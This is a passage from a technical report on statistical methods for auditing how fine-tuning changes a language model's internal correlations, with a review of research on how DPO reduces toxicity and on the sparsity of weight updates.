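Some tests for language models produce p-values, but for a different null hypothesis. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models were trained from independent random starting weights. Someone might use such a test to check whether one company had copied another's model.

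The test relies on the order of neurons in an MLP being arbitrary. Reordering them along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Random initialisation and the usual training algorithms treat all positions the same, so every ordering of a trained model's neurons was equally likely. The analyst can therefore run a permutation test that compares the two models' actual similarity with their similarity after random reorderings of the first model's neurons.

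A faster version pairs each neuron in one model with a similar neuron in the other, using their weights or activations. In related models, neuron 5 in one tends to match neuron 5 in the other, while in independent models the matches are in random order. A rank correlation between the neurons' positions and their matches' positions gives the p-value.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues applied their tests to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had been fine-tuned on 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as its base model was trained on.

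For a base model and its fine-tuned version, rejecting this null hypothesis only confirms that they share an origin. This is a useful preliminary check against a mismatch like the one in OLMo 2, where the main release of the base model was not the true starting point. But a tiny p-value doesn't show how much fine-tuning changed the model. A more general version of the test can also match individual layers, for example to find which layers of Llama 3.1-8B the developers reused in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. However, it finds what two models share rather than the changes an auditor is looking for.

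### Measurements before and after further training

No published study appears to have tested which correlations between units change when a model is fine-tuned. The closest measurements give one score per pair of models.

In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues measure how well they can match the correlation matrices of two models that process the same texts. They train one encoder per model to turn each matrix into a short list of numbers, so that the two lists for the same text are similar. On new texts, the matching score is roughly the probability that a matrix is closer to the other model's matrix for the same text than to a matrix for another text. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

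Zheng and colleagues compared a checkpoint of Pythia-160M at training step 127,000 with checkpoints from 1,000 to 16,000 steps later. The relative difference in the weights grew from 1.6 to 8.7 per cent, but the matching score stayed above 0.96. They take this as evidence that the pattern of correlations persists through fine-tuning. However, Pythia's original training ended at step 143,000, exactly 16,000 steps after the first checkpoint, so the later checkpoints probably came from the same pretraining run, not from fine-tuning.

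The matching score is also a poor measure of change. GPT-2 and Pythia scored 0.92 even though they have different starting weights and training data. Each model has its own encoder, so if fine-tuning altered the same correlations in the same way on every text, the fine-tuned model's encoder could learn to compensate. The score would then stay high despite a large, consistent change, which is the easiest kind for a two-sample test to detect.

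In a second comparison, LLaVA, a vision-language model built on the text model LLaMA, scored only 0.68 against LLaMA on image captions. He and colleagues conclude that learning to process images substantially altered the text-related correlations. Both papers give the same score to four digits, so they are probably reporting a single measurement. Surprisingly, LLaVA and LLaMA matched less well than GPT-2 and Pythia, even though one was built from the other. The captions may be part of the reason, since they are usually a single sentence and correlations over so few tokens are very noisy. He and colleagues also took LLaVA's text activations from runs that included the image, which LLaMA cannot process, so the low score could reflect different inputs as well as different weights.

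Liu and colleagues use independent component analysis, a standard method in brain imaging, to find 64 groups of units in each model that are active together. They average the activity of each group's main units at every token, correlate every group in one model with every group in the other, and report the largest of the 4,096 correlations. It was 0.95 for LLaMA2-7B and its chat version and 0.96 for Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version. At least one group therefore behaves almost the same after fine-tuning, but the other groups could have changed completely without lowering the score.

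The same study illustrates how hard it is to relate CKA to the amount of fine-tuning. LLaMA2-7B-chat had a CKA of 0.74 with Vicuna, another fine-tuned version of LLaMA2, but 0.998 with a Chinese version that was trained on 35 times as much additional text as Vicuna.

*Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts* (2025) compares individual neurons before and after fine-tuning, but it measures which neurons respond to a given instruction, not how neurons correlate with one another. In LLaMA-2-7B, fine-tuning increased the number of instruction-specific neurons, mainly in the early and late layers. The number could increase without changing the correlations, which don't depend on a neuron's overall level or scale.

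In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) use correlations and permutation tests to study attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They measure a head's activity at each token by the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream. Heads in the same layer read the same stream, so their activity tends to rise and fall together even if they do unrelated things. Li and colleagues therefore remove the part of each head's activity that is predictable from the stream's overall size. Someone comparing units across checkpoints may need a similar correction, because a change in how the stream's size varies from token to token could shift many correlations at once.

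Li and colleagues use permutation tests to check whether the structure within one model is stronger than chance. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, heads that share some of their weights had an average absolute correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.18 for other heads in the same layer. They also compare GPT-2 with Pythia-160M and find clearly different patterns, but they cannot subtract the matrices entry by entry because the two models' heads do not correspond one to one. They leave checkpoints of a single model to future work.

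## A worked test on a base model and its fine-tuned version

Published research contains most of the parts of a test for two checkpoints, although nobody appears to have assembled them. The test below is a construction for one layer of a small language model such as Pythia-160M, whose residual stream has 768 units. It uses the product model from the amnesia study, in which a factor α_j multiplies all of unit j's correlations, and texts take the place of people. The analyst would:

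1. Sample a set of texts and run both checkpoints on every one of them.
2. Correlate every pair of units across the tokens of each text, as Zheng and colleagues do in graph probing.
3. Fit one factor α per unit, with the base model's correlations as the baseline.
4. Estimate the standard error of each factor from the variation between texts.
5. Flag the units whose factors differ from 1 by more than chance and ordinary training would explain.
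6. Check whether the flagged units affect what the model does.

Both checkpoints must receive the same tokens. A chat model usually expects special markers around each speaker's turn. If only one checkpoint received them, they could cause differences unrelated to the weights.

### Texts or training runs as replicates

A language model with fixed weights produces the same activations for the same text, apart from rounding differences. Random variation in the comparison therefore comes from the choice of texts and from training, because a run with a different random seed or order of examples would have produced different weights.

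If texts are the replicates, the conclusion covers this pair of checkpoints and other texts from the same source. This suits an auditor who has to approve one particular model. However, a sample of ordinary web pages may contain no text that triggers the behaviour the auditor is worried about, in which case the test provides no evidence about that behaviour.

Testing a claim about a fine-tuning recipe, such as the claim that a certain kind of safety training weakens certain correlations, requires several training runs. Measuring a single run on 10,000 texts gives a very precise estimate, but only for that run. The analyst would fine-tune the base model several times, average each run's correlation matrices over many texts, and count each run as one replicate. Because all the runs start from the same base model, the result would apply only to that model.

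Texts may also depend on one another, for example when several come from the same website or long document. Efron (2009), in *Are a set of microarrays independent of each other?*, found hidden dependence of this kind in gene-expression data. In a heart-disease study, Efron looked for blocks of similar consecutive samples among 44 healthy subjects, and only three of 5,000 random reorderings had a stronger block pattern than the real order. In a prostate cancer study of 102 men, apparently the one whose data Cai and colleagues used for the maximum test, the measurements drifted during the study.

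Such dependence can make standard errors too small. Permutation and bootstrap methods also need independent replicates, so they do not solve the problem. An analyst should treat all excerpts from one document as one replicate.

### Replacing the hypothesis of equality

The global null hypothesis of equal correlation matrices is almost certainly false for two checkpoints with different weights. Each correlation depends continuously on the weights, so even a small update will usually change it slightly. An update that only rescaled the activations would leave the correlations unchanged, but training would produce one only by coincidence.

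With enough text, the test will therefore reject the null for almost any fine-tuned model. Suppose one correlation near zero changed by 0.001. With n independent tokens per checkpoint, the standard error of the difference is about √(2/n), so the change would reach the maximum test's threshold of 5.2 standard errors at about 54 million independent tokens. Public text collections are much larger than that.

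One solution is to set a minimum size of change, δ, and test whether a unit's factor differs from 1 by more than δ:

```
z_j = (|estimated α_j − 1| − δ) / s_j
```

Here s_j is the standard error of the estimate. With δ = 0.05, a unit whose true factor is 0.98 would almost never count as changed, however many texts the analyst used. Choosing δ is difficult because there is no established value for language models. An auditor could base it on experiments that measure how much a unit's activity has to change before the model's answers change.

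The other solution is to compare the model under audit with copies of the base model fine-tuned on harmless data for the same number of steps and at the same learning rate. The model under audit is unusual if its test statistic is larger than nearly all of theirs.

With K harmless copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1), so a p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 copies. That is enough to test one statistic per layer, such as the largest change in any unit. Testing each unit separately with a Bonferroni correction would require 15,359 copies.

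The analyst could reduce this number by assuming that each unit's factor is normally distributed across harmless runs. Even then, ten runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, so a unit's factor would have to lie roughly seven standard deviations from their average instead of four.

What the result means also depends on the harmless data used to train the copies. If the copies are trained to follow instructions, large changes will count as normal, and a small harmful change may not stand out. If they are only trained further on web text, nearly any instruction-tuned model will look unusual.

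### How many independent tokens a text contains

Because neighbouring tokens are related, 1,000 tokens from one text contain less information than 1,000 unrelated tokens. Efron gives a formula for this loss, which Faran and colleagues cite for successive moments in a brain scan:

```
T_eff = T / (1 + (T − 1) × ψ²)

T = 1,000 and ψ² = 0.01:    T_eff = 1,000 / 10.99 ≈ 91
```

T is the number of tokens, and T_eff is the number of independent tokens that would estimate the correlations equally well. ψ² is the average squared correlation between the activations at two tokens. The correlation is squared because a covariance is an average of products of two units' values. If two unrelated, normally distributed units each have values that correlate at 0.1 between two tokens, the products of their values at those tokens correlate at 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

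Weak dependence between tokens can therefore greatly reduce the effective sample size if it affects every pair. In Efron's heart-disease data, the roles of genes and samples are reversed, so the correlation between two samples is calculated across 20,426 genes. Those genes are correlated, with a root mean square correlation of 0.241, and by the formula they are equivalent to about 17 independent genes.

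The value of 0.01 for ψ² is only an illustration, but there is good evidence that activations within a text are related. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured how similar a model's activations are at two positions in a text, using five models that included Pythia-160M. The similarity decreased slowly with distance and was generally greater in deeper layers. At long distances it levelled off above zero because each text has its own average activation. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the signal for a feature continues after the tokens that activate it, and fades more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones.

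It matters whether the dependence is local or extends over the whole text. The table compares two invented cases that have similar effects at 1,000 tokens.

| Correlation between tokens | Independent tokens in 1,000 | Independent tokens in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 up to 50 tokens apart, then zero | 102 | 1,002 |
| 0.1 at every distance | 91 | 99 |

If the dependence between tokens is local, a text ten times as long contains about ten times as much information. If it extends over the whole text, the extra tokens add almost nothing, and the analyst should use more texts instead of longer ones. Ten separate texts of 1,000 tokens would together contain about as much information as 910 independent tokens.

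Subtracting each text's average activation removes the part of the dependence that is constant over the text, as Cagnetta and Acevedo show. Correlating units within each text, as graph probing does, has the same effect. For example, if two units are both more active in legal texts than in recipes, that relationship appears in a correlation matrix computed from all the texts together, but not in one computed within a single text. An analyst who expects fine-tuning to alter such relationships should also compare the units' average activations across texts.

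A single value of ψ² is also a simplification. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *Priors in Time* that the similarity between tokens depends on their position in the text as well as the distance between them. They also found that the 500 preceding tokens can explain up to 80 per cent of the variance in a token's activations. Some of this would happen by chance, because any 500 vectors span a large part of the activation space.

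Estimating ψ² from the activations is also difficult. Efron proves that correlations between the rows of a data table can make its columns look correlated, so correlated units can make unrelated tokens look related. The formula is still useful for planning how many texts to collect, but it is safer to base the standard errors on how much the results vary from text to text, which already includes the effect of dependent tokens.

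### Using the same texts for both checkpoints

Most two-sample tests assume independent groups, but here both checkpoints are run on the same texts. An unusual text that raises a correlation in the base model will probably raise it in the fine-tuned model too. This shared error cancels when the analyst subtracts one correlation matrix from the other. A formula for independent groups doesn't account for the cancellation, so its standard errors are too large and the test loses power.

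Faran and colleagues' method does not yet cover such paired comparisons, so the analyst has to adapt it. One way to test whether anything changed is to swap labels within texts:

1. Compute the largest standardised change in any unit from the real data.
2. For each text, toss a coin. If it lands heads, exchange the base model's matrix for that text with the fine-tuned model's.
3. Compute the largest standardised change again.
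4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the results.

The permutation procedure in sLED pools all the observations before dividing them at random. With paired data, this could put both versions of a text in the same group, and differences between texts would then add noise to the comparison. Swapping labels within each text keeps one version in each group. Taking the largest change over all units also reduces computation, because computing a separate p-value for each unit that is small enough to pass a Bonferroni correction would require more than 15,000 repetitions.

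Swapping labels tests exact equality, so it does not provide the standard errors needed for a minimum size of change. A jackknife does. The analyst leaves out one text from both checkpoints at the same time, estimates the factors again, and repeats this for every text:

```
s_j² = (N − 1)/N × sum over i of (α_j without text i − average of these estimates)²
```

N is the number of texts. Faran and colleagues also offer a jackknife, but theirs leaves out one person at a time from one group and adds the two groups' variances, which would ignore the shared error. With 10,000 texts, the analyst could leave out blocks of 100 texts. N would then be the number of blocks, and the method would need only 100 new fits.

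The sandwich estimator needs a similar change. In Faran and colleagues' version, each person contributes separately to the middle matrix U. Here the analyst would first add the two contributions from each text and then measure how much these sums vary between texts.

### A power calculation

Suppose every pair of units in the base model has a correlation of 0.1, and fine-tuning adds unrelated noise to unit 1, which multiplies all its correlations by 0.9 and so lowers them to 0.09. The analyst has the equivalent of 10,000 independent tokens from each checkpoint, or about 110 texts of 1,000 tokens if each text counts as 91 independent tokens. Suppose first that the analyst runs the two checkpoints on different texts.

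The standard error of one difference is √(2/10,000), or 0.0141, so a change of 0.01 is only 0.7 standard errors. Pooling K independent pairs multiplies that 0.7 by √K. Running one test per unit also lowers the threshold.

| Evidence about unit 1 | Standard errors | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | 0.7 | 5.2 |
| 767 pairs, if all were independent | 19.6 | 4.0 |
| 767 pairs, if worth 20 independent ones | 3.2 | 4.0 |
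| 767 pairs, if worth 10 independent ones | 2.3 | 4.0 |

For the test to succeed at least half the time, the row must be equivalent to at least 32 independent pairs. It can't be equivalent to 767, the most favourable figure, because the errors in unit 1's correlations would be nearly independent only if the other units were nearly uncorrelated with one another. A unit can correlate at 0.1 with at most 100 mutually uncorrelated units, since the squares of those correlations can't add up to more than 1.

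The formula that Faran and colleagues use for the errors of sample correlations gives a more realistic figure. If every pair correlates at 0.1, the errors of two correlations that share unit 1 correlate at about 0.095. The 767 pairs then carry about as much information as 767 / (1 + 766 × 0.095), or about 10, independent pairs, and the change is only 2.3 standard errors. Fitting the full product model instead of averaging the row raises this only to about 2.5, even with ideal weights.

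Some geneticists also hoped that pooling test statistics across thousands of genes would make up for having few samples, but *Diverse correlation structures in gene expression data* (2007) reports that the effective sample size of the pooled data appears to be much smaller than they had hoped.

Using the same texts for both checkpoints helps much more. If the added noise is the only change, most of the sampling error is common to both checkpoints and cancels. The standard error falls to about a third, and the change in unit 1 becomes about seven standard errors, above the threshold of 4.0. The change in a single pair would still be only 2.2 standard errors. The gain would be smaller if fine-tuning had also altered the other units, because the two checkpoints would then share less of their error.

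Without pairing, the analyst would need about 340 texts instead of 110 to reach the threshold half the time. That is still few compared with the roughly 10,000 texts that Zheng and colleagues processed for each model. With 10,000 texts, the change in even a single pair would be 6.7 standard errors without pairing, so the analyst would no longer need pooling to detect it.

At that sample size, the bigger problem is that the test detects changes too small to matter. In this idealised example, the paired test with 10,000 texts could detect a factor of 0.9996. The analyst therefore needs either a minimum size of change or a comparison with harmless retraining. Pooling is more useful when the replicates are training runs, because an analyst may have only ten, fewer than the 14 patients in the amnesia study.

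### Computing the factors

Faran and colleagues say that computation is a major challenge for their method. For 768 units, the matrix of error covariances used to compute their weights has 294,528² entries, or about 87 billion, and takes up nearly 700 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry. For an MLP layer of 3,072 neurons, it would have 22 trillion entries. They suggest using sparse matrices, an approximate inverse or parallel computing.

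A simpler solution is unweighted least squares, the extreme case of their blended weights, which treats the errors of all the pairs as if they were unrelated and equally large. If all the other factors stay fixed, the best value for one factor then has a simple formula:

```
α_j = sum over k of (r_jk × θ_jk × α_k) / sum over k of (θ_jk × α_k)²
```

Here r_jk is the average correlation of units j and k in the fine-tuned model, θ_jk is the current estimate of their original correlation, and k runs over all units except j. The analyst can update each unit's factor in turn and repeat until the factors stop changing. No step needs a matrix larger than 768 by 768. Since θ_jk appears in both sums, unit j's strongest correlations have the most influence on its factor.

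Unweighted estimates remain valid, but they can be less precise. In Faran and colleagues' simulations, dropping the weights completely gave larger variances than a partial blend. The loss of precision would be small in the example above, because ideal weights hardly improve on the unweighted fit when every pair correlates equally. It could be larger in a real layer with a few strong hubs. The standard errors do not rely on the errors being unrelated, because the jackknife and the sandwich estimator measure how much the results vary between texts.

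### Units with extreme activations

Some language models have a few residual stream units that take extremely large values on certain tokens, often the first one in the text. A single such token can dominate a correlation. Suppose two unrelated units each have a standard deviation of 1 in a text of 1,000 tokens, except that both have a value of 100 on the first token. This token adds about 10 to their covariance and to each of their variances:

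```
value of 100 on the first token:    correlation ≈ 10 / (1 + 10)     = 0.91
value of 50 on the first token:     correlation ≈ 2.5 / (1 + 2.5)   = 0.71
```

If fine-tuning halved the value on the first token and changed nothing else, the correlation would fall from 0.91 to 0.71. In a group of three or more such units, the product model would give each unit a factor of about 0.89. The units would appear to have become less closely related throughout the text, although only one token had changed. Using thousands of texts would not correct this, because the same thing happens at the start of each one.

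The analyst should therefore run the test with and without the first few tokens, and look for other tokens with extreme values. The analyst can also replace each unit's activations in a text with their ranks, so that in a 1,000-token text the largest value becomes 1,000, however large it was. Rank correlations measure something slightly different from ordinary ones, but the analyst can still fit the factors and estimate their standard errors from the variation between texts. If a unit's result is significant only with the extreme tokens included, the analyst should report a change on those tokens instead of a general loss of correlation.

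### Testing variances and correlations together

Added noise and a weaker shared signal can produce the same factor for a unit, so the analyst cannot tell from the factor alone what caused the change. Variances help distinguish the two, so the analyst needs to test both variances and correlations without raising the overall rate of false alarms.

Sattler and Pauly propose a combined test of variances and correlations. It calculates the difference between the two models in each variance and each correlation, then simulates how much each difference would vary by chance if the models' covariance matrices were equal. The test sets an equally strict limit for each difference, so that if the matrices are equal, the chance of any difference exceeding its limit is 5 per cent.

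If a correlation exceeds its limit, the relationships between units have changed. If only variances exceed theirs, the test has found changes in the units' spread but no evidence of changed relationships. The software by Sattler and Jedhoff reports one p-value for the variances, one for the correlations and one for both together. They describe the overall p-value as the larger of the other two, but it should be the smaller, because either kind of difference is enough to reject equal covariance matrices.

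They compared brain-wave data from women with three diagnoses, ranging from memory complaints to Alzheimer's disease. The test for equal covariance matrices gave a p-value of 0.024, while the test for equal correlation matrices gave 0.60. The evidence for a difference therefore came mainly from the variances, which an analyst could not have known from testing only the covariances.

The combined test would need several changes before it could compare two checkpoints. It assumes that the groups are independent. Sattler and Pauly's main simulations have only five variables, so they provide little evidence of its accuracy for hundreds of units. For a 768-unit layer, the list would contain 295,296 differences, and simulating them would require a covariance matrix about as large as the one that makes the weighted fit impractical.

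A smaller version would test one variance and one factor α for each unit, for a total of 1,536 tests. A Bonferroni correction would raise the threshold only from 4.0 to about 4.2 standard errors. Swapping labels within texts could provide a common threshold that also accounts for the dependence between the tests. The analyst could put variances on a comparable scale by using the log of the ratio of each unit's two variances.

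### Checking what a flagged unit does

A statistically significant factor does not show that the unit itself changed or that the change affects the model's behaviour. The product model can flag unchanged units when only a small group of other units changed. We can check for this by comparing the unit's activations in the two models token by token. If they are almost identical, the unit did not change, and its factor must be significant because the units it correlates with changed. Medical researchers cannot make this comparison when the patients and controls are different people.

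To find out whether a real change matters, the analyst has to intervene in the model. Setting a unit to zero, as Zheng and colleagues did with hubs, shows whether the unit is important, but an important unit may have changed in a way that makes no difference. A more direct experiment would replace the unit's activations in the fine-tuned model with the base model's activations at the same tokens. If the behaviour introduced by fine-tuning weakens, the change in that unit helped cause that behaviour.

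This replacement would also undo any change in the unit's mean and scale, which the correlation test ignores. To isolate the change in its pattern of activity, the analyst could rescale the base model's activations first:

```
new value = m_B + sd_B × (x_A − m_A) / sd_A
```

Here x_A is the unit's activation in the base model, and m and sd are its mean and standard deviation in the base model (A) and the fine-tuned model (B). The unit then has its fine-tuned mean and standard deviation, but varies across inputs as it did in the base model.

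The experiment needs a control, because changing any unit may disturb the model. Cagnetta and Acevedo's work on persistent features is a useful example. They tested whether these features make activations at different positions similar by removing one feature at a time from the activations. Removing a persistent feature reduced the similarity by 3 to 13 per cent, depending on the model and the texts, compared with at most 0.7 per cent for a control feature that was active at the start of the same passage but did not persist.

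They also measured the similarity to tokens just after the passage, where the persistent feature was no longer active. In most of the models the effect was much smaller there, but in Pythia-160M it was still about 8 per cent, compared with 12 to 13 per cent inside the passage. Much of the effect in that model therefore did not depend on the feature being active at both positions, which would not have been clear without this second control.

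Unflagged units with a similar variance would be suitable controls for a flagged unit. The analyst should alter their activations by the same average amount as the flagged unit's, because a larger disturbance tends to do more damage whatever its pattern. With 100 such controls, the flagged unit's effect should exceed at least 95 of theirs. If the test flagged several units, the analyst should also replace them all at once, since each may have too small an effect to measure on its own.

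## Preference training against toxicity: a change spread over all neurons

A test that flags individual units is most useful when fine-tuning changes only some of them, but research has found that training a model to avoid toxic text, such as insults and slurs, causes small shifts in nearly all neurons. Earlier research had attributed the effect of this training to a few neurons becoming less active.

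Both lines of research used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a model on preferences. Each training example contains a prompt, a preferred continuation and a rejected one. DPO adjusts the weights to reduce

```
loss = −log σ( β × [ log( P_new(preferred) / P_old(preferred) )
                   − log( P_new(rejected)  / P_old(rejected)  ) ] )
```

P_new and P_old are the probabilities that the model being trained and the original model assign to a continuation, β is a constant, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the preferred continuation gains probability relative to the rejected one.

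### The case for a few toxic neurons

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 MLP neurons. The output of each MLP is a sum with one term per neuron:

```
MLP output = m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + ... + m_4096 v_4096
```

Here m_i is neuron i's activation on the current token. The value vector v_i is a fixed set of weights that determines what the neuron adds to the residual stream, and it can make particular words more likely.

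To find neurons that promote toxic words, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last layer's activations to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. The probe, which was about 94 per cent accurate, gives a direction in the residual stream, and they selected the 128 neurons whose value vectors were most closely aligned with it. Many of these vectors promote swear words or insults.

Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. DPO lowered it from 0.453 to 0.208. After DPO, the toxic neurons that Lee and colleagues examined were less active on the same prompts, although the neurons' own weights had hardly changed. When the researchers made seven toxic neurons easier to activate in the DPO-trained model, its toxicity returned to about the original level.

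These results are strong evidence that DPO left the model able to produce toxic text but taught it to avoid activating that ability. Lee and colleagues also traced this avoidance to tiny changes in the value vectors of many neurons in earlier layers, which shifted the residual stream away from the region where the toxic neurons fire. Even in this account, the cause was spread over many neurons, and only the final step depended on a few.

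### Patching the toxic neurons

If DPO works mainly by dampening the toxic neurons, dampening them alone should produce most of its effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested this prediction in GPT-2 medium and three larger models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024, revised 2025). Andrew Lee, the first author of the earlier study, is a co-author.

They used activation patching, which transfers activations from one model to another to see how the output changes. They averaged each neuron's activation in the DPO-trained model over the same 1,199 prompts and 20 generated tokens per prompt. They then set the activations of the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity in the original model to these averages. The toxicity scores come from a different classifier, so they can't be compared with those of Lee and colleagues.

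| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | Original model with 256 neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

The toxic neurons therefore account for 2.5 to 24 per cent of the effect, so most of it must come from elsewhere. Their share is still far more than an even one, since 256 neurons are only 0.26 per cent of the MLP neurons in GPT-2 medium and 0.06 per cent of those in Llama-3.1-8B.

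This is consistent with the experiment with seven neurons, which showed that making those neurons easier to activate can produce toxic text. It did not show that DPO had reduced toxicity mainly by dampening them. A more direct test would restore the toxic neurons' original activations in the DPO-trained model and measure how much of the toxicity came back.

### Small shifts in opposite directions

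Yang and colleagues found that DPO barely changed the weights. Every value vector had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with its original. But activations shifted across all the MLP neurons, by an average of 0.66 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and up to 16.71 per cent in Mistral-7B.

A neuron's toxic contribution here is its activation multiplied by how far its value vector points in the probe's direction. Between 52 and 58 per cent of neurons, depending on the model, contributed less toxicity after DPO, and the rest contributed more. The overall reduction was the total decrease minus the total increase, both of which were large.

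A hypothetical example shows why a few neurons account for so little of such a change. Suppose 53,000 neurons each lower toxicity by one unit and 47,000 each raise it by one unit. The net reduction is 6,000 units, and any 256 neurons can account for at most 256 of them, or 4.3 per cent.

A neuron can lower its toxic contribution in four ways, because its value vector can point towards or away from toxicity and its activation can be positive or negative. Negative activations are common because these models use activation functions that give many inactive neurons a small negative value instead of zero.

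| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Change that lowers toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Becomes less positive |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Becomes more negative |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Becomes more positive |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Becomes less negative |

Patching only the toxic-aligned neurons with positive activations, the kind Lee and colleagues had considered, reproduced 41 per cent of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium and 2 to 7 per cent in the other models. Patching all four groups reproduced 121 per cent in GPT-2 medium, 85 per cent in Llama, 94 per cent in Gemma and 117 per cent in Mistral. The result can exceed 100 per cent because the patch leaves out the neurons that DPO pushed towards toxicity. Patching those neurons instead made all four models more toxic than they were originally.

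Any neuron whose toxic contribution fell must belong to one of the four groups, so the grouping is not a discovery about how the models are organised. Reproducing DPO's effect took more than half of all the neurons, which is a more informative result. The groups' percentages are also not additive. In Mistral, patching 256 toxic-aligned neurons had ten times the effect of patching all of the roughly 71,000 toxic-aligned neurons with positive activations.

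The classification also depends on using a single direction for toxicity. When Yang and colleagues used three directions for different kinds of toxic language in GPT-2 medium, about 75 per cent of value vectors pointed towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another.

They then reduced toxicity without training the model, by changing the activations of 55 per cent of the neurons by 1 per cent each, in a direction set by the neuron's group. Toxicity fell at least as much as with DPO in all four models, with a small loss on a measure of text quality. Many tiny changes can have a large combined effect if they are coordinated. If 10,000 neurons each push the residual stream 0.001 units in the same direction, they move it 10 units, but with random signs they would typically move it only 0.1.

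### What a correlation test could miss

Yang and colleagues measured average activations, not correlations, so their results do not show whether DPO changed any correlation matrix. A correlation test would not detect a constant shift in a neuron's activation or a pure rescaling like the 1 per cent edit.

In the patching experiment, setting neurons to their average post-DPO activations reproduced most or all of the fall in toxicity. Correlations don't change when only the averages shift, so an auditor who compared only correlations might miss the change that did most to reduce toxicity.

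A widespread change is also weak evidence that the model learned anything about toxicity. Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.004 at most) between a neuron's activation shift and its alignment with the toxic direction, and concluded that the shifts were largely random. They did not compare these shifts with those from similar training on meaningless preferences.

*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* examines weights instead of activations. It compares DPO on real preferences with a control, DPO on the same pairs after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of them. On new examples, the model trained on real preferences favoured the preferred answer 65 per cent of the time and the control 51 per cent, which is about chance. Yet the two weight updates had the same size and almost the same distribution of strong and weak directions.

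The updates did differ in direction. Those from two runs on real preferences had a cosine similarity of 0.084 with each other, while the control's update had similarities of 0.040 and 0.001 with them. Some of this difference may come from shared training examples. Still, models trained on half-swapped preferences would make a good baseline for the worked test, because they show how many units change when the model learns no useful preference.

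### How a sparse cause has a dense effect

Even a change to one weight can spread through the whole network. Suppose fine-tuning adds δ to the weight through which neuron i writes to unit r of the residual stream. Ignoring normalisation and attention, the immediate effects are

```
change in residual unit r              =  δ × m_i
change in the input to later neuron j  =  δ × m_i × k_jr
```

where k_jr is the weight with which neuron j in the next MLP reads unit r. Just after the altered layer, only one residual unit has changed, so the change is variable-sparse. In the next layer, every neuron that reads this unit receives a different input. In Pythia-160M, this would normally mean all 3,072 neurons, which in turn write to all 768 residual units. Attention heads can also carry the change to later tokens.

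The layer an auditor tests therefore affects whether a change looks sparse. A test on a late layer combines that layer's changes with those accumulated from earlier layers. To separate them, the auditor could run the base model, feed its activations into the same layer of both checkpoints, and compare the outputs. Any difference would come from that layer's weights. Repeating this for every layer would show where the changes begin, but it would miss small changes that matter only in combination.

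### Are the weight updates sparse?

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that preference training and other kinds of reinforcement learning leave most weights unchanged. They compared released models before and after this training and counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights were unchanged. For DPO, the figures were 81.4 per cent in an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model and 95.2 per cent in a 70-billion-parameter one. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged.

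These updates were sparse but not low-rank. In the smaller Tulu model, the update matrices had an average rank of 99.8 per cent of the maximum. A sparse matrix can have full rank if, for example, it is 768 by 768 with non-zero entries along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Only 0.13 per cent of that matrix's entries are non-zero.

The updates affected many layers and units, and nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of unchanged weights. Each MLP neuron in the 8-billion-parameter model takes input from 4,096 residual units, so if the changes were evenly scattered, about 760 of its input weights would have changed. Every neuron could therefore behave differently even though 81 per cent of the weights were unchanged.

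Later work found that much of the sparsity came from rounding. Many models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits, so a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size is usually rounded away. For example, a weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 for the stored value to change, but a typical step in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003.

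Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training with 32-bit weights. The models performed identically, but their weight updates were no longer sparse. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99 per cent of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99 per cent kept the same bfloat16 value. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* reports that in its own fine-tuning runs, 77 to 98 per cent of bfloat16 weights never changed, but at most one in about 100,000 32-bit weights stayed the same. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes, in an analysis that includes DPO, that 32-bit updates can change every weight.

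Rounding does not explain where the visible changes occur. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models trained from the same starting point with different data and reinforcement learning methods. In one layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by about 58 per cent, against about 43 per cent expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along rows and columns of the attention matrices, so some units received more visible changes than others. But the chance figure implies that about 60 per cent of the weights in that layer had changed, so the changes were not confined to a few units.

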